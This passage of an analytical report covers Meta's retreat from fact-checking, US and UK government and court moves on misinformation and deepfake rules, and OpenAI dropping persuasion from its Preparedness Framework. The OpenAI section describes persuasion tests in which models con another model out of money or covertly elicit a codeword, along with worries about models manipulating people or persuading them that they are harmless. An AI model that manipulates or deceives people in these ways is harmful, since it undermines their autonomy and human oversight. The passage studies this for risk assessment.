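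The figures also exclude some effects by design. A post that the narrower hateful-conduct rules permit no longer counts as a violation, so loosening a rule can lower the reported prevalence of violations even if users see more of the same material. Meta's summaries give no prevalence figure for the kind of misinformation that American fact-checkers used to label.

Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and later that it had cut them by more than 75%. It had switched off some error-prone systems and required more confidence before removing content. But it was also removing less, which can reduce mistakes without improving accuracy. For example, if a company that removes 1,000 posts a week, 150 of them wrongly, cuts its removals to 250 at the same error rate, it will make about 38 mistakes a week, a fall of 75%.

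A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta began publishing for its worldwide enforcement in late 2025. In the third quarter, precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This suggests a modest improvement on the error rate of "one or two in ten" from December 2024, if Meta measured both the same way. Meta cautions that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions, and that the people who label the samples make mistakes.

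Errors continued to matter in politics. On 17 October 2026, during a push for early voting in the United States, Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for several hours and then blamed "mistakes". McSherry (2026) notes in *Social Media When Elections Are Close* that the Oversight Board was among the critics.

### The Oversight Board's criticism and Meta's reply

Meta did not consult the Oversight Board before the January 2025 changes, as Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* points out. In November 2025 Meta asked the Board for advice, but only on which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes outside the US. It did not ask whether the notes worked or how they compared with fact-checking.

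The Board answered in March 2026. It thought notes could improve free expression if they were fast, numerous and safe from manipulation. But delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside information raised "serious doubts" about whether they could deal with harmful misinformation. The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries with repressive governments, a history of organised disinformation or an ongoing conflict, at least until Meta could show that its safeguards worked. It also advised against introducing notes shortly before or during an election that faced serious risks those safeguards could not handle. It asked Meta to report every six months on how it applied these criteria.

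Meta replied that it was "implementing in part". It promised to update the Board and consider the criteria, including possible delays around elections, but did not commit to the six-month schedule or to excluding any country.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public could not yet see the notes, and professional fact-checking continued during the test, according to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026). But Meta said it wanted notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. The Oversight Board responded by urging Meta to keep fact-checking alongside them, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026).

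### Was it cost or politics?

Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the January 2025 changes to fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with high error rates. Cost may also have been a motive, but it is a weak explanation for ending fact-checking. Meta has said it spent more than $100 million supporting fact-checking between 2016 and 2022, or about $17 million a year worldwide, while its 2024 revenue was about $164 billion.

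Three weeks after the announcement, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts, $22 million of it for his presidential library. The settlement cost more than an average year of fact-checking. It came too late to have caused the policy change, but it suggests that Meta was willing to pay for better relations with the new president. Trump had earlier threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked Trump on 7 January whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "Probably", though that is evidence only of what he believed about Zuckerberg's motives.

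Meta's staff cuts are weak evidence that it ended professional fact-checking to save money. In January 2025 it announced that it would dismiss about 5% of its workforce, but it was cutting low performers across the company. Saving money is a more plausible motive for Meta's plan, announced in December 2025, to have language models take over more of its content review over the next few years, with less human involvement.

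Where Meta dropped fact-checking is better evidence of its motive. It ended the programme only in the United States, where the political pressure was, and kept it in every EU country except Malta, which fits a political motive better than a financial one. European law could explain why the programme survived in Europe, but not why it survived in Latin America. Meta may also have started at home for a practical reason, since it said from the beginning that it would refine notes in the United States before introducing them abroad.

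The difference between countries may not last. Meta renewed its foreign fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less funding, according to media reports cited by the Oversight Board. In a report on its European commitments, updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating whether they applied to its products. In *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, Bell (2026) wrote that the company's September announcement suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. Political pressure best explains where and when the retreat began, but if Meta ends the remaining programmes too, American politics alone will be a less convincing explanation for the whole policy.

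### Platforms before the 2026 midterm elections

*US Election Platform Preparedness Comparative Analysis* (Frances-Wright, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) compared the election rules of Meta, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, including whether each platform removed or downranked false information about how to vote. Two years later, the institute behind the analysis found that the written rules were no longer the main difficulty.

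ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026*, published on 22 October 2026, covers the same platforms. Its central finding is that the platforms have built AI into search, chat, media creation and moderation while disclosing little about how these systems work, how they are tested or how far they have replaced people. Vetted researchers have a legal right to data in the EU, but any access in the United States is voluntary, so outsiders there would struggle to detect when platforms don't enforce their policies.

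The assessment also found that platforms had scaled back fact-checking and safety teams in favour of user notes and automated systems. It acknowledges that these can operate at greater scale, but describes their use as the main form of oversight during a fast-moving election as "an untested proposition". That description is a little generous, since X relied heavily on notes in 2024 and left most of the sampled election falsehoods uncorrected. Meta's notes system was newer, and its plans for the midterms combined user notes with official voting alerts on Facebook, which election officials have used to send more than a billion notifications, according to Meta (2026).

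Speed remained a problem on X. Corbeil and Ferentinos describe an AI-generated video attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Researchers linked the video to a Russian influence operation. The original post drew little attention for 12 hours, then gained more than 850,000 views after larger verified accounts amplified it. X eventually removed it, but copies continued to circulate.

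## How US officials and courts removed misinformation and deepfake rules

YouTube, X and Meta rewrote their own rules, whatever pressure they were under, but governments can also retire a category directly. In 2025 the Trump administration told a federal agency to remove misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, and a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates and officials). Companies are still allowed to have their own rules on both subjects, but federal regulators are now investigating how platforms enforce such rules.

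### The edits to NIST's risk framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on how organisations can identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, included an instruction to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

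CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so there was nothing on that subject to eliminate. NIST did discuss both under the heading "information integrity" in a July 2024 companion document on generative AI, but the White House's instruction names only the main framework. The part of the instruction about diversity does apply to existing text, because the framework advises organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that handles AI risks.

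In late August 2026, 13 months after the instruction, NIST's web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". No revision seems to have appeared by early December, so the administration has announced this retirement but not completed it. Companies that use the framework can still measure whatever they like, but they know which subjects NIST has orders to drop.

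### Narrower remits for the US and UK institutes

The administration had already changed the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST that tests advanced models. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its agreement with the institute's research partners. NIST had also removed work on labelling synthetic content and asked the partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

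Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The original institute had focused partly on the spread of misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025). The renamed institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government stressed that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that others were dealing with those matters, which would mean the work had been moved rather than dropped.

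Officials also played down how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Kyle said its work "won't change". But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as "deeply concerned". If Hogarth was right, the government mostly gave up a subject the institute had done little work on.

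The British announcement came days after the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The timing suggests that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, but it might have made the same choice anyway if it wanted a smaller and more technical remit.

### Were the categories political?

The administration argues that the government should not encourage AI developers to favour one side of a public argument. In the Action Plan, the White House wrote that the AI systems it buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". In an executive order, it accused diversity programmes of distorting facts about sex, gender and race, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). The argument about misinformation reflects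 a reasonable worry, because someone has to decide which claims are false. If a federal agency lists false claims as a risk, companies may take that as a hint about what to suppress.

Critics reply that nobody can build a chatbot without making such choices. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued this in response to a later federal proposal. Developers refine their models with human judgements about which answers are better, and no stage of training is "purely factual". On this view, deleting a category replaces one set of values with another.

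The administration's own policy supports the critics here. A government that buys only truthful AI must have officials who decide what is true, which is the power the administration objected to. It also kept a related category, malicious deepfakes. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that the Action Plan treats them as a growing threat, particularly when someone submits fabricated evidence to a court. It is often easier to establish whether a recording is genuine than whether a political claim is misleading, so measurement difficulty could explain why the deepfake category survived and the misinformation category didn't. But the White House cited no failed test or error rate. It said it objected to the categories' politics, and that was probably its real reason.

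### California's two deepfake laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued the same day. The video platform Rumble, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and X later filed their own suits, and the court combined the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*.

| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Platforms with at least a million users in California | People who distributed election deepfakes |
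| Main duty | Remove or label reported deepfakes | Not to distribute them; satire needed a disclaimer |
| Who could sue | Candidates, officials and government lawyers, for a court order | Anyone who received the material, for damages |
| Ground of defeat | Section 230 | First Amendment, and vagueness |
| Final ruling | 20 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |

Both laws covered "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally made or altered images, audio or video that a reasonable person would wrongly take for a genuine record. Under AB 2655, a Californian could report such a video, and the platform had 36 hours to reply. If the video showed a candidate saying something she never said, and was reasonably likely to hurt her chances, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report during the 120 days before the election. Earlier in the campaign, the platform only had to label it.

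Platforms risked a lawsuit for leaving a video up but not for removing one by mistake. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) argues that this would push platforms to remove too much. To show the workload, it cites the roughly 224 million user reports of all kinds that X received in the first half of 2024, more than a million a day, and the at least 866 people who would count as candidates in California's 2026 elections.

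Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrode all of AB 2655, so he did not need to weigh those burdens. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) confirmed the ruling. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. A California Senate committee had warned that a challenge on this ground was likely.

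California appealed on 19 September 2025. It argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no discretion over the deepfakes it covers, and so does not punish them for decisions they make as publishers. X replies that Section 230 forbids taking away this discretion. X also says that platforms would still have to make difficult judgements, since the law exempted satire without defining it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not appear to have ruled yet.

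A win for California would not necessarily restore the law. Mendez never decided whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, because the state agreed not to enforce it against online services. The challengers' lawyers raise the First Amendment question again in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

AB 2839 applied mainly to people who distributed deepfakes, and a federal court struck it down on constitutional grounds. California defended its deepfake laws by arguing that deepfakes were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California answered that defamation and fraud require more than content "reasonably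 likely" to do harm.

Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint. It could prohibit a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but not one of her rescuing a drowning child, because only the first would hurt her chances. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but held that California had not used the least restrictive means. He also found the law too vague.

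The dispute over Kohls's video shows why vagueness mattered. The video used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice and made her appear to call herself a "diversity hire". Newsom said such a video "should be illegal" and later said he had signed a bill to make it so. But according to X's brief, when Mendez heard arguments about AB 2839, the state's lawyers would not say whether the video counted as materially deceptive.

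X's lawyers gave a harder example from the other side of politics. Harris's campaign posted a clip of JD Vance responding to the charge that Republicans are anti-union by saying "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ended just before he added "but not me and not Donald Trump", which made it deceptive even though every word in it was real. These are problems of definition that a company would also face if it banned election deepfakes voluntarily.

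### What the Supreme Court decided about pressure and moderation

The Supreme Court ruled on two related disputes in the summer of 2024. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about COVID-19 and elections. The Court rejected the case 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue. They needed evidence that a particular platform had restricted their posts because of pressure from a particular official, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started before officials contacted them.

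The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had broken the law. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The difficulty in *Murthy* was proving cause, and anyone who suspects that political pressure made a platform drop a rule faces the same difficulty.

Techdirt describes a 2026 ruling that Pam Bondi, then Trump's attorney general, violated the First Amendment by getting Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps. Bondi had supplied the proof herself by boasting about it on Fox News.

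*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A state cannot override those choices just because it wants a better balance of opinions. The Court left open how far this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

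This protection applies equally to platforms that ban or permit false claims about elections. *Kohls v. Bonta* does not stop a platform from removing the deepfakes that California tried to outlaw.

### The FTC's inquiry into platform "censorship"

On 20 February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked the public for evidence that technology companies had banned users or hidden, demonetised or removed their posts. The request covered ride-sharing and event-planning services as well as social media, according to *FTC chair announces inquiry into ‘Big Tech censorship’* (Nusca, 2025). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that firms might have broken the law "by silencing and intimidating Americans for speaking their minds" (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC to Investigate Big Tech’s Content Moderation Practices for ‘Censorship’*, 2025). The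 FTC received more than 3,000 comments.

By the end of August 2026, the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube, according to unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026). Under the agency's theory, YouTube deceived users if it led them to expect they could post certain material and then removed it or suspended them. Ferguson summarised the principle as "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them." The FTC had not accused YouTube of wrongdoing, and no lawsuit seems to have followed by early December. Such a case has little precedent, and some of the agency's career staff privately disagreed with bringing it.

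On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed extending similar reasoning to AI. In a draft policy statement, it argued that a developer may deceive customers by distorting a model's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that the motives the agency lists include responding to public pressure over politically sensitive answers. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully. Comments closed on 31 July (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

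The draft's implications for an election rule are unclear. A chatbot that corrects a false claim of fraud is being accurate, but one that refuses to discuss election results at all withholds accurate information. The FTC would have to work out whether the developer chose that refusal for fear of mistakes or for political reasons. It would also have to decide how much accuracy the company had promised, since it considers truth and accuracy to often be "implicit objectives" of a user's request (quoted in TechFreedom, 2026).

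Both efforts closely follow the president's priorities. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and an executive order had required the agency to issue a statement on AI. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, expects commissioners to be more responsive to the president's wishes when he can dismiss them at will. Sperry (2026) argues in *Censorship-by-Proxy* that the administration has redirected coercion over speech through the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, rather than ending it.

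### The legal risks of keeping or dropping a category

As courts have mostly applied American law, a platform faces little legal risk whether it removes a post or leaves it up. Section 230 blocks most private lawsuits over either decision, and the First Amendment protects the platform's editorial choices from the government. A company that drops a rule on election falsehoods because it fears losing in court would be overestimating that risk.

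A company that keeps the rule can win in court and still spend years paying lawyers and answering subpoenas. The FTC's theory also gives companies a reason to write precise rules or to have fewer of them, because a vague category leaves more room for a claim that reviewers went beyond the published text. AI developers that sell to the government could also lose contracts if officials consider their models biased. The settlements that Meta and YouTube paid Trump show that companies sometimes would rather pay than defend a moderation decision to the end.

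A company in the United States faces few comparable risks if it drops a rule openly. If it stops enforcing a rule but leaves the text online, Ferguson's principle should also apply, because users who relied on the rule did not get what the company promised. X avoided some of this risk in 2022 by disclosing that it had stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rule. Yet the reported investigation of YouTube concerns only content that the company banned or demoted. An agency concerned only with broken promises would also ask about forbidden content that platforms left up, so this omission is evidence of a political motive.

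In the US, companies face more legal pressure over harms to children than over election falsehoods. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing platforms to hook young users, and Meta agreed to pay a group of states as much as $18 billion to settle similar claims, Insurance Journal reports. These cases concerned product design rather than individual posts, and judges have been less willing to apply Section 230 to such claims. A company that weakens its protections for children could therefore face jury trials as well as criticism. The main legal duties to keep acting against election falsehoods come from abroad, especially the EU.

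## OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk

OpenAI's persuasion category covered how well an AI model can change people's minds, whereas the rules that YouTube, Meta and X changed covered what people may post. From December 2023, OpenAI's policy was to rate its major models on persuasion before releasing them. In April 2025 it dropped the category and left persuasion to its rules on how models behave and how customers use them.

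### The 2023 framework

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta on 18 December 2023. It tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to gain resources, copy itself or improve itself. OpenAI chose them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

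Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI mainly worried that models would make it cheap. A polished podcast or a long conversation with a campaign volunteer can change minds, but both take people a lot of work. A model could produce any content within its abilities for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined most of the risk levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

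| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | It would be like hiring a huge, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, marketing or scams |
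| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if its safeguards kept every category at Medium or below. If a model stayed at Critical in any category, OpenAI had to stop developing it.

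OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and did not define a "country-wide change agent", which presumably means someone like the leader of a national movement. But it mentioned elections or democracy in its reasons for both upper levels, so election interference was part of the category from the start.

### How OpenAI tested persuasion

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes the most direct tests. In the text tests, GPT-4o wrote articles and chatted with participants about selected political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on participants' opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the professionals in three of twelve comparisons. That put it just over the Medium threshold, which OpenAI had set in advance.

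To test GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, presumably to avoid swaying one. Participants listened to a recorded clip or held a spoken conversation, and OpenAI measured the change in their hypothetical party preference. GPT-4o's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations shifted opinion 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, hardly any effect remained (0.8% for GPT-4o's conversations and −0.72% for its clips). OpenAI rated the voice mode Low.

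GPT-4o scored Low in the other three categories. A model's overall rating was the highest of its four category ratings, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

From o1 onwards, OpenAI used tests that it could easily repeat on each new model. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes four of them:

- ChangeMyView takes its name from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies to real posts, and human evaluators scored these and real human replies from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 scores and worked out how often a random reply from the model beat a random human one.
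- In the parallel generation test, people saw two short political messages from different models and picked the more persuasive.
- In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100.
- In MakeMeSay, a model tried to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without working out what the word was.

OpenAI rated the first o1 models Medium for persuasion, as Sherwood News reported in *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?*, and gave the same rating to a later version of o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports. The first o1 models scored in roughly the 70th to 80th percentile of humans on ChangeMyView. With safeguards on, they won about 40% of MakeMeSay games and got a payment in about 11% of MakeMePay conversations. The later version of o1 and o3-mini both reached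 the 80th to 90th percentile on ChangeMyView, and people preferred o1's political messages to GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time. Without safeguards, o3-mini won 73% of MakeMeSay games and got a payment in 79% of MakeMePay conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, gives a MakeMeSay success rate of 72% for GPT-4.5 and 24% for deep research.

These numbers are less alarming than they look. On ChangeMyView, the evaluators judged arguments about somebody else's opinion, so the test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. In MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, the victim was another AI model. o3-mini usually got a payment, but it got only 9% of the money available, or about $11 per payment. No test could show whether a model matched a country-wide change agent. OpenAI kept o3-mini below High because it did not outperform top human writers, which is a different and probably easier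 standard.

By February 2025, OpenAI had its own doubts about its persuasion tests. In its *deep research* system card, it wrote that the agent was too slow and used too much computing power to suit a mass persuasion campaign. It added that real-world persuasion depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which the tests didn't capture. OpenAI was therefore "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion".

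### The five criteria of April 2025

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, introduced the term Tracked Category and five criteria for becoming one. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they failed.

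Suppose a small group uses a model to hold a million private conversations with voters before a close presidential election, and the conversations change the result.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A changed election result does neither by itself, so it is severe only if something worse follows. A president who won through manipulation could start a war or wreck an economy, but so could one who won honestly, and nobody could know in advance that the manipulated result would be worse. OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence that excludes persuasion, so the most natural reading is that it did not consider persuasion severe enough. However, the definition does not exclude all of the old category. A model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost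 anyone into acting against their own interests, could surely help to kill thousands of people.

For a risk to count as **plausible**, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. The first part of the pathway is easy to describe, and OpenAI did so in 2023 when it wrote that a High model could dramatically affect elections. The second part, from a changed election result to mass death or economic damage, is again the weak step.

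The **measurable** criterion requires tests that "closely track" the potential for the severe harm. OpenAI's persuasion tests mostly covered single messages and short games, while the million conversations would depend on choosing the right voters and perhaps returning to them. Other researchers kept measuring persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether AI models could persuade other models, including ones that played voters, and reported a 75.3% success rate for GPT-4o. But simulated voters may be much easier to sway than real ones. OpenAI's voice study was better evidence because it measured the party preferences of real people and checked them again a week later. Whether election persuasion meets the criterion depends on how strictly one reads "closely".

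To be **net new**, an outcome must be one that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if the same actor could not have achieved it before at that scale or for that cost. Election persuasion arguably meets this second test when the threat comes from a small group, even though people have run influence campaigns for a long time. A million ten-minute conversations take about 167,000 hours. At $20 an hour, human canvassers would cost about $3.3 million, which a government or a national campaign could afford and most small groups could not.

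The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Persuasion is slow, opponents can answer it before election day, and voters can choose differently next time. But if investigators discover the million conversations only after the winner takes office, there may be no practical way to undo the result for years.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this last criterion is the only technical explanation he could find for the exclusion. He accepts part of the reasoning behind it, since a harm that society can deal with after it starts needs less preparation. But he argues that persuasion may be hard to reverse because people who have been persuaded would not want to reverse it. This is a good argument about very persuasive models, but severity seems to be the better explanation for ordinary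 election interference.

### What moved and what ended

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, says that the company will instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The change log in the framework gives the same list. OpenAI moved its handling of persuasion out of the framework, and it disclosed this more clearly than many of the changes that Zhu catalogued.

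The new arrangements largely predated the April change. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI cited, which prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, dates from February 2025. The deep research card from the same month already listed targeted investigations of influence operations and "improper political activities", along with training models to refuse political persuasion tasks. OpenAI had used these measures alongside its persuasion ratings, and after April it used them in place of the ratings.

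OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion before release, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The first models released under version 2 of the framework were o3 and o4-mini. According to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assessed both models against the High threshold in the three Tracked Categories, which no longer included persuasion.

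Dropping the category would matter most if a model turned out to be far more persuasive than expected. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI was supposed to discover this before release and hold the model back until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, but the 2025 rules do not require it to check. The model may refuse to write propaganda, and investigators may catch customers who get round the refusals, though they can do so only after release. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasive capabilities but set no threshold for acting on the results.

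The old duty was probably weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) for each kind of misuse, and to have outside experts audit the results. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored both promises.

OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited as examples its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. Such records can help people recognise a fake video, but they do little about a chatbot that argues well and is open about being a chatbot.

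### Why nuclear risk kept a place

In the same revision, OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risk from a tracked category, where it had been since 2023, to a new list of Research Categories. These are capabilities that might cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. For each, OpenAI promises to develop its account of the threat, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes.

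OpenAI said it demoted nuclear risk because building a weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and because nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Its earlier tests of o3-mini had run into this limit. OpenAI used no classified information in them, and warned that it therefore could not assess some of the steps in making a weapon. In those tests, ten specialists held 123 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They rated 61 conversations Low and 54 Medium. They first rated the other eight High, but further reviewers lowered all eight ratings.

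Persuasion seemed to have a similar measurement problem. OpenAI had tests but doubted that they captured the real danger, and it had said two months earlier that it was looking for a better approach. OpenAI created its list of Research Categories partly for capabilities that need more research before they can be measured rigorously, so persuasion would have fit there well. Measurement difficulty can therefore explain why persuasion stopped being a Tracked Category, but not why OpenAI removed it from the framework. OpenAI may have concluded that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm as it defines the term, or it may have preferred to deal with the subject elsewhere.

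Mowshowitz likewise could accept the nuclear demotion as a matter of priorities, but he was "definitely not okay" with dropping persuasion entirely. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the company's reasoning and got back a recommendation to make persuasion at least a Research Category. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer can depend a lot on how one asks.

### The argument over the removal

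An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He thought it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service because the risk is hard to evaluate before release. He also found it more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk that AI will help with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack.

His point about testing is strong. A developer can ask a model virology questions before release and learn something about the help it could offer, but it cannot observe in advance how millions of users will spread the model's messages or whom they will target. OpenAI also raised this difficulty before it dropped the category, which makes the concern more credible.

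The point about ambivalence is weaker, because OpenAI itself describes its Tracked Categories as "dual-use". Knowledge of biology and computer security has good uses, and so does persuasion. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

AI Lab Watch called the new framework "totally inadequate" overall but said that removing persuasion "seems right". It was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but not much about the ability to change people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. OpenAI had put both under one heading, although winning an argument with good evidence is very different from tricking a person into saying a codeword. It could have split the category, as it did with model autonomy in the same revision, and kept the part about deception.

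Mowshowitz objected to the change. He accepted that society at large should handle much of the lower-level risk, but argued that no social response could cope with a model that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything, partly because it could persuade people that it was harmless. A preparedness framework exists to track such abilities before they become dangerous, and he feared that OpenAI would now start tracking them too late.

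Courtney Radsch, whose affiliations include the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context". Persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, or people under authoritarian governments. Most of these harms fall well short of thousands of deaths, so she disagrees with OpenAI's definition of severe harm rather than with how the company applied it.

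Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned against lowering the priority of a risk just as AI systems seem to be "inching up" on it. The test results partly support her. MakeMeSay success rates rose from about half for the first o1 models to over 70% for o3-mini and GPT-4.5. But deep research scored much lower, and no model had reached the High risk level.

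Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI and founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The published ratings give no sign that persuasion was about to block a product, because the old rules let OpenAI release models rated Medium. The company may have expected its models to reach High soon, but no public document shows this.

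Saving money on tests is a more plausible commercial motive. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and a survey of 3,800 voters is too slow for that. But MakeMePay and MakeMeSay ran without human participants, so OpenAI could have kept them at little cost. There is even less evidence of political pressure. The change came a month after Wired reported that NIST had cut AI safety from its research agreement, but no official is known to have asked OpenAI for the change, and the company kept its ban on political manipulation.

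OpenAI took up the subject again in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation", but in its separate Frontier Governance Framework. Its decision that summer to rewrite the Preparedness Framework had more to do with computer security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decision came after a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

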